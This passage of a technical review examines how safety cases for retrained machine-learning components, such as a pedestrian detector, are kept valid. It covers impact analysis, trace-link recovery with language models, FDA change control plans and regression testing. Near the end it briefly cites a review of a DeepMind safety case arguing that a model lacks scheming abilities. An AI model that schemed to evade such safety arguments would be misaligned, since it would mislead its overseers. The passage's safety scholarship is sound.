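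Part of the variation arises because the analysis is hard to separate from the rest of the job. A developer who has to reproduce a fault and step through the code learns most of what is needed to fill in the form by doing so. Some developers also reuse answers when they fix the same fault in several versions of the system.

The engineers struggled to find the requirements and documents that a change affects, and to choose tests for its indirect effects. Deciding what a change does to the code was apparently easier, since nobody mentioned it among the main difficulties. Several also had trouble seeing the point of the analysis, or persuading colleagues of it. One was unsure how far to trust the result: "I'm not sure whether my answers are true or not."

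This finding probably applies more strongly to learned components. When a team retrains the detector, the code may not change, so the remaining work is the kind these engineers found difficult. The hours do not apply to retraining, because they describe one company's bug fixes, and an analysis after retraining may be quick to write but lead to weeks of new tests. The published results are also preliminary and cover only some of the interview questions.

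*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues, 2018) reports similar complaints from people who work with assurance arguments. Participants valued the arguments as a way to discuss safety across disciplines, but they lacked tools and experienced staff, and the arguments were poorly integrated into development.

### What the published methods offer

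In *Safety Case Maintenance*, Cârlan, Gallina and Soima reviewed publications from 2000 to 2020 and found 65 papers describing 26 approaches to keeping a safety case up to date. Only two of the approaches were part of commercial tools.

| Property | Approaches, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Find only the elements that a change affects directly | 15 |
| Also follow the effects through the argument | 8 |
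| Regenerate parts of the argument from templates instead | 3 |
| May mark elements that the change does not affect | 17 |
| Measure the size of the effect | 2 |
| Give no guidance on updating the argument | 9 |

Eight of the methods follow effects through the argument, including those of Kelly and McDermid and of Kokaly and colleagues. One of the two quantitative approaches is a version of Jaradat's sensitivity analysis, which works on hardware failure rates. The other aims to calculate how a change alters confidence in the argument, but its publications give no details of the calculation.

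Guidance on updating assurance arguments covers only a few situations. For instance, seven approaches recommend verifying the system again after a change to its requirements or design, but do not explain what to do with the argument if the new result is negative. This often happens after retraining. If a retrained detector misses 3% of pedestrians, the team needs to know whether to narrow the operating domain, collect more data or return to the old model.

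The review also identifies no approach that handles a changed assumption about the system's surroundings, so engineers have to check everything that depends on the assumption by hand. This slightly overstates the gap, since Cârlan and colleagues mention a platform called AMASS that can update a component's contracts after such a change. Still, the review and the survey together suggest that operating conditions are a weak point in both research and practice. Cârlan's later method for learned components addresses part of the problem by starting from a change in the range of inputs.

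The reviewers classified the approaches from their publications and did not run them on a common example. The table therefore shows how many approaches may raise false alarms, but not how many alarms an engineer would have to work through. The reviewers define accuracy as freedom from false alarms. They have no criterion for the more dangerous error, failing to mark an affected element, so an unsound approach could still do well in the review.

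### Showing engineers what has changed

One of the 26 approaches, Safety Artifact Forest Analysis (SAFA), has been tested with engineers. Agrawal, Khoshmanesh and colleagues presented it in *Leveraging Artifact Trees to Evolve and Reuse Safety Cases* (2019). SAFA compares two versions of a system. For each hazard, it follows the trace links to collect the requirements, design decisions, code, assumptions and tests meant to prevent it. It arranges these in a tree and colours additions green, deletions red and modifications blue. It also adds warnings and advice, such as to look for other evidence if a test has been removed.

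The researchers used it on Dronology, a system that coordinates small drones. In the first version, two drones that came too close had to stop and hover. Field tests showed that real drones could not reliably stop in time, so the second version required them to slow down gradually as they approached each other. The new version also steered the drones by sending them velocities instead of points to fly to. The team's simulator did not reproduce this correctly, so simulation results no longer counted as evidence, even though nobody had altered the simulator. An old miss-rate result becomes unsuitable in the same way when a car gets a new camera.

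Two researchers who had worked on Dronology listed the changes relevant to its 13 hazards and found that the changes affected eight of those hazards. SAFA displayed all of these changes with the intended warnings. This is an easy test, because a program that compares two sets of linked records should find every recorded difference.

The user trial is more informative. Ten people with industrial experience watched a ten-minute tutorial and then examined six hazards in about 45 minutes. For each hazard, they judged whether the system had changed in a way that might affect safety. Each participant saw three hazards as separate old and new trees and the other three in SAFA's coloured view, with half the group starting on each display. Participants identified 80.6% of the potential problems when using the separate trees. With the coloured view, they noticed all the marked changes and took significantly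 less time, and all but one preferred it.

The comparison favours SAFA somewhat. One participant pointed out that the separate trees did not show changes inside an artefact, such as an edited piece of code, so people using them could hardly have found those changes. The percentages measure only whether people noticed changes, and noticing a coloured box is easier than judging what it means for safety. The researchers chose hazards with substantial changes, so the trial does not show whether users would recognise a harmless update. If a trace link is missing, the item it should lead to appears in neither display.

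SAFA would colour a retrained detector's weights file blue after every update, but an engineer would learn more from the reason for the update. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2023), in *Leveraging Traceability to Integrate Safety Analysis Artifacts into the Software Development Process*, propose collecting such reasons from developers as they work. A developer who replaces a design decision fills in a form with the reason, the alternatives and the arguments for and against. For code changes, a plugin prompts the developer to explain each modified class and shows which fault that class helps to prevent.

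The example is a drone that must stay out of restricted airspace. The old design checked for restrictions continuously during flight, while the new one checks only when the drone plans a flight path, which is more efficient. The coloured tree shows that one design decision has replaced another. The stated reason shows that the developers wanted to save effort, which should prompt a safety analyst to ask what happens if an area closes after the drone has planned its route.

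The paper shows prototype screens but does not test them with users. The interviews suggest that developers who see little point in a form may write very little in it. Even a careful explanation of a change to a trained network can leave out harmful effects. An analyst who reads "Added 500 images in low sun" learns what the team wanted to improve and which results to look at first, but not that the new weights miss more children.

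### Recovering missing links automatically

SAFA and the impact analyses described earlier can only follow links that have been recorded, so researchers have tried to recover missing links from the text of the artefacts. Typically, a program compares one artefact with every possible match and ranks the candidates, and a person accepts or rejects them. Researchers measure the program's recall, which is the share of the true links that it finds, and its precision, which is the share of its proposed links that are true.

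For a long time, programs that propose trace links could not achieve both high recall and high precision. Guo, Cheng and Cleland-Huang (2018), in *Semantically Enhanced Software Traceability Using Deep Learning Techniques*, report that on data of industrial size, a recall above 90% often required extremely low precision. If a project has 100 missing links and a program finds 90 of them with a precision of 5%, an engineer has to look through 1,800 proposals to find the 90 correct ones.

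Older programs linked artefacts by the words they shared, but related artefacts often have few words in common. In a train control system that Guo and colleagues studied, one requirement is that an "Administrative Toolset" must display the software version on board a locomotive, while a related design document describes an "Operational Data Panel". Connecting the two requires knowing that the panel belongs to the toolset.

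Language models are better at this. Alor, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of LLMs for Documentation to Code Traceability*, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o3-mini on two open-source projects that began after the models' training data ended. They scored the links with F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The best model reached 79.4% on one project and 80.4% on the other, compared with 54.2% and 69.3% for the best older method. These models are now well out of date, and current ones would probably score higher.

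A high F1 score does not guarantee that few links are missing. A program that finds every true link with a precision of 67% has an F1 score of 80%, and so does one that makes no false proposals but misses a third of the links. For impact analysis, the first is much better. A false link costs an engineer some time, while a missing one can lead the analysis to mark an affected claim "reuse". *Synergistic Enhancement of Requirement-to-Code Traceability* (2025) therefore also reports F2, which gives recall more weight:

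F2 = 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*)

With a precision of 60% and a recall of 90%, F1 is 72% and F2 is 82%. Swapping the two values leaves F1 at 72% but lowers F2 to 64%.

Missing links are a bigger problem when an analysis has to follow several links in a row. The chain from a hazard to a test result in the SMIRK safety case has six links. A program with a 90% chance of finding each link, independently of the others, would have only a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of recovering the whole chain. The models in the study by Alor and colleagues got the end points of such chains wrong in fewer than 2% of cases, but their success in capturing the exact steps between them ranged from 13% to 80%. Some of their false links came from similar names, and others from assumptions about how software of that type is usually organised.

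Recall is also hard to measure in real projects, because someone would first have to find all the true links. *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026) used language models to connect project goals and tracking issues with online discussions. It reports how many of the top five proposed links were correct but gives no figure for recall, since no complete list of the true links exists. A safety team could likewise check every proposed link and still not know which links the program had missed.

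According to *TraceLLM* (2026), the choice of examples in the prompt can also significantly affect the quality of the links. A team that uses recovered links should therefore record the model and prompt that produced them, and check the links again if either changes. *ReqToCode* (2026) notes that all recovery methods work after the fact, and proposes making the links part of the code from the start.

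For a learned component, a good provenance record already links the dataset, settings and weights. Recovering links is more useful where people describe the connections in prose, such as those between hazards, data requirements and test descriptions. A language model might have detected that SMIRK's test for partly visible pedestrians was linked to the wrong data requirement. The experiments above linked documents to other documents or to code, so they do not show how well a model would recover links to datasets and trained networks. For now, a language model is best used to suggest links beyond those engineers have recorded, and a lack of suggestions is not evidence that the links are complete.

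### Teams that retrain

The survey, the interviews and the SAFA trial all concern conventionally programmed systems. The review of production practice by Nirujan and colleagues comes closer to addressing retraining, but most of its direct evidence about developers comes from public code.

In one study in the review, Foalem and colleagues examined 85 open-source projects that use software libraries for fairness, privacy or explanations. The projects' developers mostly logged training scores, settings and system performance, and rarely logged results for separate groups. In the earlier example, such a log would show that the new detector's overall miss rate had fallen, but not that it had risen for children. If developers of safety-critical products do the same, they will lack the records to notice this kind of regression.

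Zampetti and colleagues studied 53,925 open-source repositories. Developers adopted simple tools for tracking experiments far more often than tools for managing the whole training process, validating models after release or detecting drift. Tools that help straight away spread more easily than those that require a team to reorganise its work. This pattern of adoption suggests that a team is more likely to know which settings produced its model than whether the model still works in service.

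Neither study focuses on safety-critical products. A car manufacturer may keep much better records than a public repository contains, and outsiders would not see them. The review may also have missed relevant work, since its search required terms such as "responsible AI" or "AI assurance", which an engineer describing the retraining of a braking system might not use. The two people who selected the studies often disagreed at first about which full texts to include, and they settled the conflicts by discussion. Their initial agreement score was 0.28, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

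The review describes proposals for railways and aviation that connect in-service monitoring to renewed safety evaluation. To test whether such a process works, researchers would have to follow a team through several updates and record, for each one, which evidence the impact analysis marked, which of that evidence was stale, and which problems were discovered only after release. They could use these records to estimate the analysis's soundness and precision.

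Assess-AI, a registry run by the American College of Radiology, tracks how well medical imaging AI systems perform across hospitals and clinics. Confirmed diagnoses are often slow to arrive, so a language model extracts a provisional diagnosis from each radiologist's report, and the registry compares it with the AI system's output. Hospital staff can then investigate disagreements. This gives developers evidence from real patients, but if the language model misreads a report, the error can look like a fault in the AI system or hide a real one. In other clinical uses, if a doctor acts on a warning and the patient stays well, nobody can tell from the outcome whether the warning was right.

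## Retraining that is approved in advance

If a team retrains its detector four times a year and needs a new approval each time, the approvals may take longer than the training. Some regulators therefore approve certain changes in advance. The developer describes a bounded class of changes, the method for making them and the tests that every new version must pass. Once the regulator agrees, the developer can release any version that stays within the class, follows the method and passes the tests.

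Suppose the team wants to add 500 images of people in low sun. If the regulator has approved one fixed version of the detector, the team needs a new approval before releasing the retrained one. If the law only requires the team to report changes, the team judges for itself whether the new detector is safe and then tells the regulator. With advance approval, the regulator judges the tests beforehand, but the team runs them and decides whether the new detector has passed.

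The assurance argument has to change too, because MISS is a claim about one weights file. It would have to become a claim that every version released under the plan misses at most 2% of pedestrians. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote argument templates for autonomous systems, including one for this situation. Its claims are that the agreed changes are adequate, that the developers will implement and deploy them correctly, and that the infrastructure for making changes is adequate.

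### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a detailed scheme of this kind, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). A manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell a device, and FDA authorises the two together. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) explains what the plan should contain. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that wants to use a plan must have it authorised.

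The plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the manufacturer expects. It also covers whether software or people will make the change, how often, and whether all devices or only those at certain hospitals will receive it. The modification protocol gives the methods for managing data, retraining, testing and releasing updates, including the pass criteria. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks.

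FDA recommends a table that links each planned change to the methods that apply to it. If a car regulator accepted such plans, part of the table for the pedestrian detector might look like this:

| Planned change | Data | Retraining | Tests | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More daylight images | Method A: new images from the 36 parts of the domain, test images kept apart | Method C: same architecture, from scratch | Method D: miss rates overall and for children, robustness | Method F: a few cars first |
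| A second type of camera | Method B: as method A, with images from both cameras | Method C | Method E: as method D for each camera, plus timing | Method F |

These are trace links, which engineers can use for impact analysis. If someone finds a fault in method C, for example, engineers need to re-examine every version made under either row.

In the impact assessment, the manufacturer compares the unmodified device to versions that each include only one of the changes, and discusses the benefits and risks of each change, including unintended bias. It also explains why the planned tests will keep the device safe and effective, how one change affects another, and what effect all the changes have together.

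When the manufacturer retrains the model, it tests the new version against both the original device and the last modified one. If the new version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release that version. It may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. Departing from the plan generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and FDA can then seize it or go to court.

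The guidance includes hypothetical examples of what a plan would cover. In one, the plan for software that analyses pictures of skin lesions allows the manufacturer to add smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification. The manufacturer can add two new phones without a new submission, but not a thermographic camera or a version for patients to use without a doctor. In another example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings. The plan lists this change, but the manufacturer still needs a new submission because it has to use a different reference standard (the method for establishing the right answer) from the one in the protocol.

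Al-Faruque (2025), in *PCCPs*, reports an FDA official's advice to include in a plan only changes that would otherwise need a new submission, and to describe them in enough detail for reviewers to trust the result. According to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, an international forum of device regulators expects most revisions to a plan to need a new authorisation, although some countries may allow minor ones without it.

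### The Fibresolve update

Fibresolve is a program that examines chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and it falls back on version 1 if any of these are missing. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, a study partly by the manufacturer's staff, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) tested the update under a PCCP. They ran both versions on the same 300 patients. The counts below follow from the percentages they report.

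| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it found, out of 83 | 34 | 37 |
| Patients without it whom it wrongly flagged, out of 217 | 29 | 26 |

The two versions agreed on 290 patients. For each of the other ten, one version was right and the other wrong. Version 2 was right about six more patients than version 1, so it must have corrected eight errors and made two new ones. A doctor who reads only the percentages would not learn about those two negative flips.

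The plan allowed version 2 to be up to 10 percentage points worse than version 1. Its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it found, was 3.6 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to +9.1. If version 2 had found three fewer patients than version 1, the interval would have run from about −9.1 to +1.2, and the update would still have been within the margin. This wide margin was less dangerous because the plan also required the device to meet its original targets, including a sensitivity significantly above 30%. With only 31 of 83 patients found, version 2 would have failed that test.

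A bigger concern is that the test patients are the same 300 the manufacturer had used to test version 1, with scans dating from 2005 to 2018. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, the summary of the decision on version 1, warns that results on these scans may not apply to modern equipment. FDA also disagreed with the original targets, because the study compared sensitivity with one standard and specificity with another in a way that favoured the device. It required a further study with modern scans after the device went on sale. Running both versions on the same old scans is a good way to find differences between them, but it cannot show how well either version works on a new scanner.

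When FDA authorised the plan is also unclear. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues write that it came with the original authorisation, which they date to 2024. FDA's summary of that decision does not mention a plan, but FDA (2025) lists "Fibresolve (with PCCP)" as cleared in November 2025. Perhaps the manufacturer submitted the plan only with the later application. FDA asks for every plan to have a title and a version number, and cites both in its authorisation letter. If the test report for an update cited them too, an outsider could check which rules the update had to meet.

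### Cars and aircraft

Under the main safety standards for cars, ISO 26262 and UL 4600, manufacturers analyse a change and then repair the safety case, according to Cârlan and colleagues. ISO 26262 recommends keeping the safety case consistent with the requirements, designs and test results it refers to. UL 4600 requires maintenance after any change to the design or intended operating environment, and highly recommends using tools for the impact analysis. Neither standard gives concrete techniques, so two manufacturers could follow the same standard and reach different conclusions about which evidence a new weights file affects.

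ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Its chapters on data, the assurance argument and measures during operation are all relevant when a detector changes. A car manufacturer that follows all three documents has a method for handling each retraining, but a standard cannot provide a regulator's consent to future versions. The manufacturer still needs an authority or assessor willing to accept a class of retrainings beforehand.

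The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that finish learning before approval and then stay fixed in service. Applicants should keep data and models under configuration management, with identified versions, baselines and change control, and should be able to trace data from its origin through the whole processing chain. This supplements the requirement links that DO-178C prescribes for ordinary software. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have worked on a joint process standard for such models, known as ARP6983 and ED-324. Fixing the model makes it clear what the authority approved, but it also means that each retrained model is a change to the approved design.

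### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the legal requirements, after a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system. A change after release is substantial if the provider did not plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for such systems or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes do not count as substantial if the provider defined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed this description has to be.

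The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet, because the EU postponed them in an amendment adopted in July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) gives August 2028 as the new date for medical devices. For high-risk uses outside regulated products, such as software that ranks job applicants, the date is 2 December 2027. Cars and aircraft fall under a separate part of the Act, where these requirements do not apply directly, so the exception would help the pedestrian detector's manufacturer little.

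In December 2025, the European Commission proposed adding change control plans to EU medical device law, and lawmakers were still negotiating the proposal in August 2026. At present, a significant change to a device can require a new assessment. Freyer and colleagues write that the cost of reassessment often leads manufacturers to sell a fixed model, even though patients and clinical practice change. The best reason for advance approval is that such a model can become less accurate while its approval remains valid.

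### How well a plan can limit the changes

The argument for advance approval has three premises: the plan limits the changes well, the tests would catch a regression, and small changes do not add up to a large one. If all three are true, a regulator has little reason to review every version.

A plan can easily limit what the developers do, for example by restricting them to daylight images, the same architecture and cameras above a certain resolution, and an assessor can check these limits against the provenance record. It is much harder to limit how the retrained model behaves, since even a new random seed causes negative flips.

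One of FDA's examples involves an unplanned change in behaviour. A manufacturer retrains software that detects when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The new model has the same sensitivity and the same rate of false alarms, but it can now also predict the instability before it begins. FDA would require a new submission before the manufacturer could advertise this ability, because the plan contains no tests for predictions. This change was useful and someone noticed it, but a harmful change might go unnoticed if nobody had planned a test for it.

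The developers could instead limit the weights, as in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, but the certified region may be too small to be useful for a deep detector. In practice, the tests therefore impose most of the limits on behaviour, and the first premise depends on the second.

FDA recommends that a plan cover a small number of specific changes, but accepts that more comprehensive testing can support a broader set. Freyer and colleagues object that a plan covers only what the manufacturer can anticipate when applying for approval, which for innovative systems is often not much. They add that in the United States, flexibility in practice depends on what the regulator is willing to accept. A narrow plan seems sensible for the pedestrian detector. The team can foresee that it will need more images of low sun, and an unforeseen need would be a good reason for a new assessment.

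### Whether the tests would catch a regression

A fixed limit can let a large regression through. Suppose the original detector misses 0.5% of pedestrians, and each new version has to pass the MISS test on 1,000 of them, which allows 12 misses. A retrained detector that misses 1%, twice the original rate, misses 10 of the 1,000 on average and passes about 79% of the time. Its miss rate is still within the 2% limit, so passing it is not a test error. But the limit does not ensure that new versions are as good as the one the regulator examined, which the regulator may have expected.

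The plan could therefore include a stricter test for regressions, which allows at most 28 misses among 4,000 pedestrians. A detector as good as the original would pass about 97% of the time, and one that misses twice as many pedestrians would pass only about 3% of the time. This test needs four times as many labelled pedestrians. The team also has to choose the numbers before it retrains, because afterwards it might be tempted to pick a limit that the new detector happens to meet.

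Larger samples do not help with properties that nobody tests. The plan also needs separate limits for groups such as children, and fresh test images. In its list of questions for manufacturers, FDA asks which subgroups are at high risk and how the manufacturer will stop its developers from learning too much about test data that they reuse.

Fibresolve shows how difficult this can be for a rare disease. Of the 300 test patients, 29 had no lung capacity measurement and went to the fallback. Only eight of those 29 had the disease, and the program found five of them. The 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity in this group runs from about 31% to 86%, so the study could hardly have detected a serious problem. The fallback is the old model, which limits the risk. A manufacturer that retrained the fallback as well would need many more such patients.

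The second premise is therefore plausible for frequent, easily measured failures but weak for rare groups and untested properties. Under advance approval, the regulator examines the tests before it can see the results. FDA does not intend to review changes again if the manufacturer followed the plan. If a test is too lenient, every later version may wrongly pass it, whereas a reviewer who saw each version's results might have noticed the problem.

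### Small changes that add up

Suppose the plan's only rule about children is that the detector's miss rate for them may rise by at most half a percentage point over the previous version. The rate can then go from 1% to 4% in six updates, all of which pass. If the plan also applies the same margin relative to the original detector, the rate cannot exceed 1.5%, apart from measurement error.

Comparing new versions only with the original is not enough either, so both of FDA's comparisons are needed. An update might lower the miss rate for children from 1% to 0.3%, and the next one might raise it to 1.2%. The second update would pass because its miss rate is only 0.2 points above the original's, even though it misses four times as many children as the detector already on the road.

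Different kinds of change can also use up the same margin. The detector needs 40 milliseconds per image and has 50 available. If larger images add 6 milliseconds and a new filter adds another 6, the detector is fast enough with either change alone, at 46 milliseconds, but with both it takes 52, and TIME is false. FDA's impact assessment should reveal such a conflict, since it covers interactions and the cumulative effect. But each additional change doubles the number of combinations, as each option does in a product line. At some point the manufacturer has to reason about combinations it has not tested, which is another reason to keep the list short.

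The original version may also stop being the reference. Many devices reach the US market because FDA finds them substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. If that older device has a PCCP, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version from before any changes under the plan. But once FDA clears a modified version in a later submission, manufacturers can compare with that version instead. Differences can then accumulate over several submissions, though FDA reviews the device each time and receives a summary of the changes made so far. A careful manufacturer would keep the first version and its test results, and compare each new version with them.

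Even then, comparing each update with the original limits accumulated change only in the properties that the tests measure. For those properties, accumulation is the easiest of the three problems to control. But if no test set contains people in wheelchairs, the detector can become slightly worse at finding them with every update while all the recorded differences from the original stay within their margins.

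### When the approval should end

A plan that allows changes should also state when the permission to make them ends, and a safety case should likewise state when it stops being valid. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a Google DeepMind safety case that relies on one of the company's language models lacking certain abilities, while the company is working to improve some of those abilities. The paper therefore recommends that reviewers ask how long a safety case is valid and why, and that the case itself explain what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

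For the pedestrian detector, the conditions might look like this:

| Event | Consequence |
|---|---|
| A new version fails a planned test | The team keeps the present version |
| Camera and radar disagree more often than a set limit | The team stops releasing updates and investigates |
| Labelled images from service show that the detector misses more than 2% | MISS no longer holds, and the manufacturer restricts or withdraws the function |
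| Two years or eight updates have passed since the last full assessment | The plan lapses until assessors have reviewed the whole safety case |

If a new version fails a test, the safety case for the current version is unaffected. Poor results in service are more serious because they cast doubt on the detector already in the cars. Monitors derived from the assumptions in the safety case can give early warning, but they detect only the kinds of change someone thought to monitor. The time limit is useful because it is cruder and prompts a review even when no monitor has raised an alarm.

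FDA asks manufacturers whether they have criteria for going back to an earlier version, but going back may not solve the problem. If the latest retraining caused the extra misses, the team can safely return to the earlier weights and their evidence. If the cause is outside the detector, such as a new kind of electric scooter that hides its rider's legs, the earlier version may miss those riders too, and its old test results will not show this.
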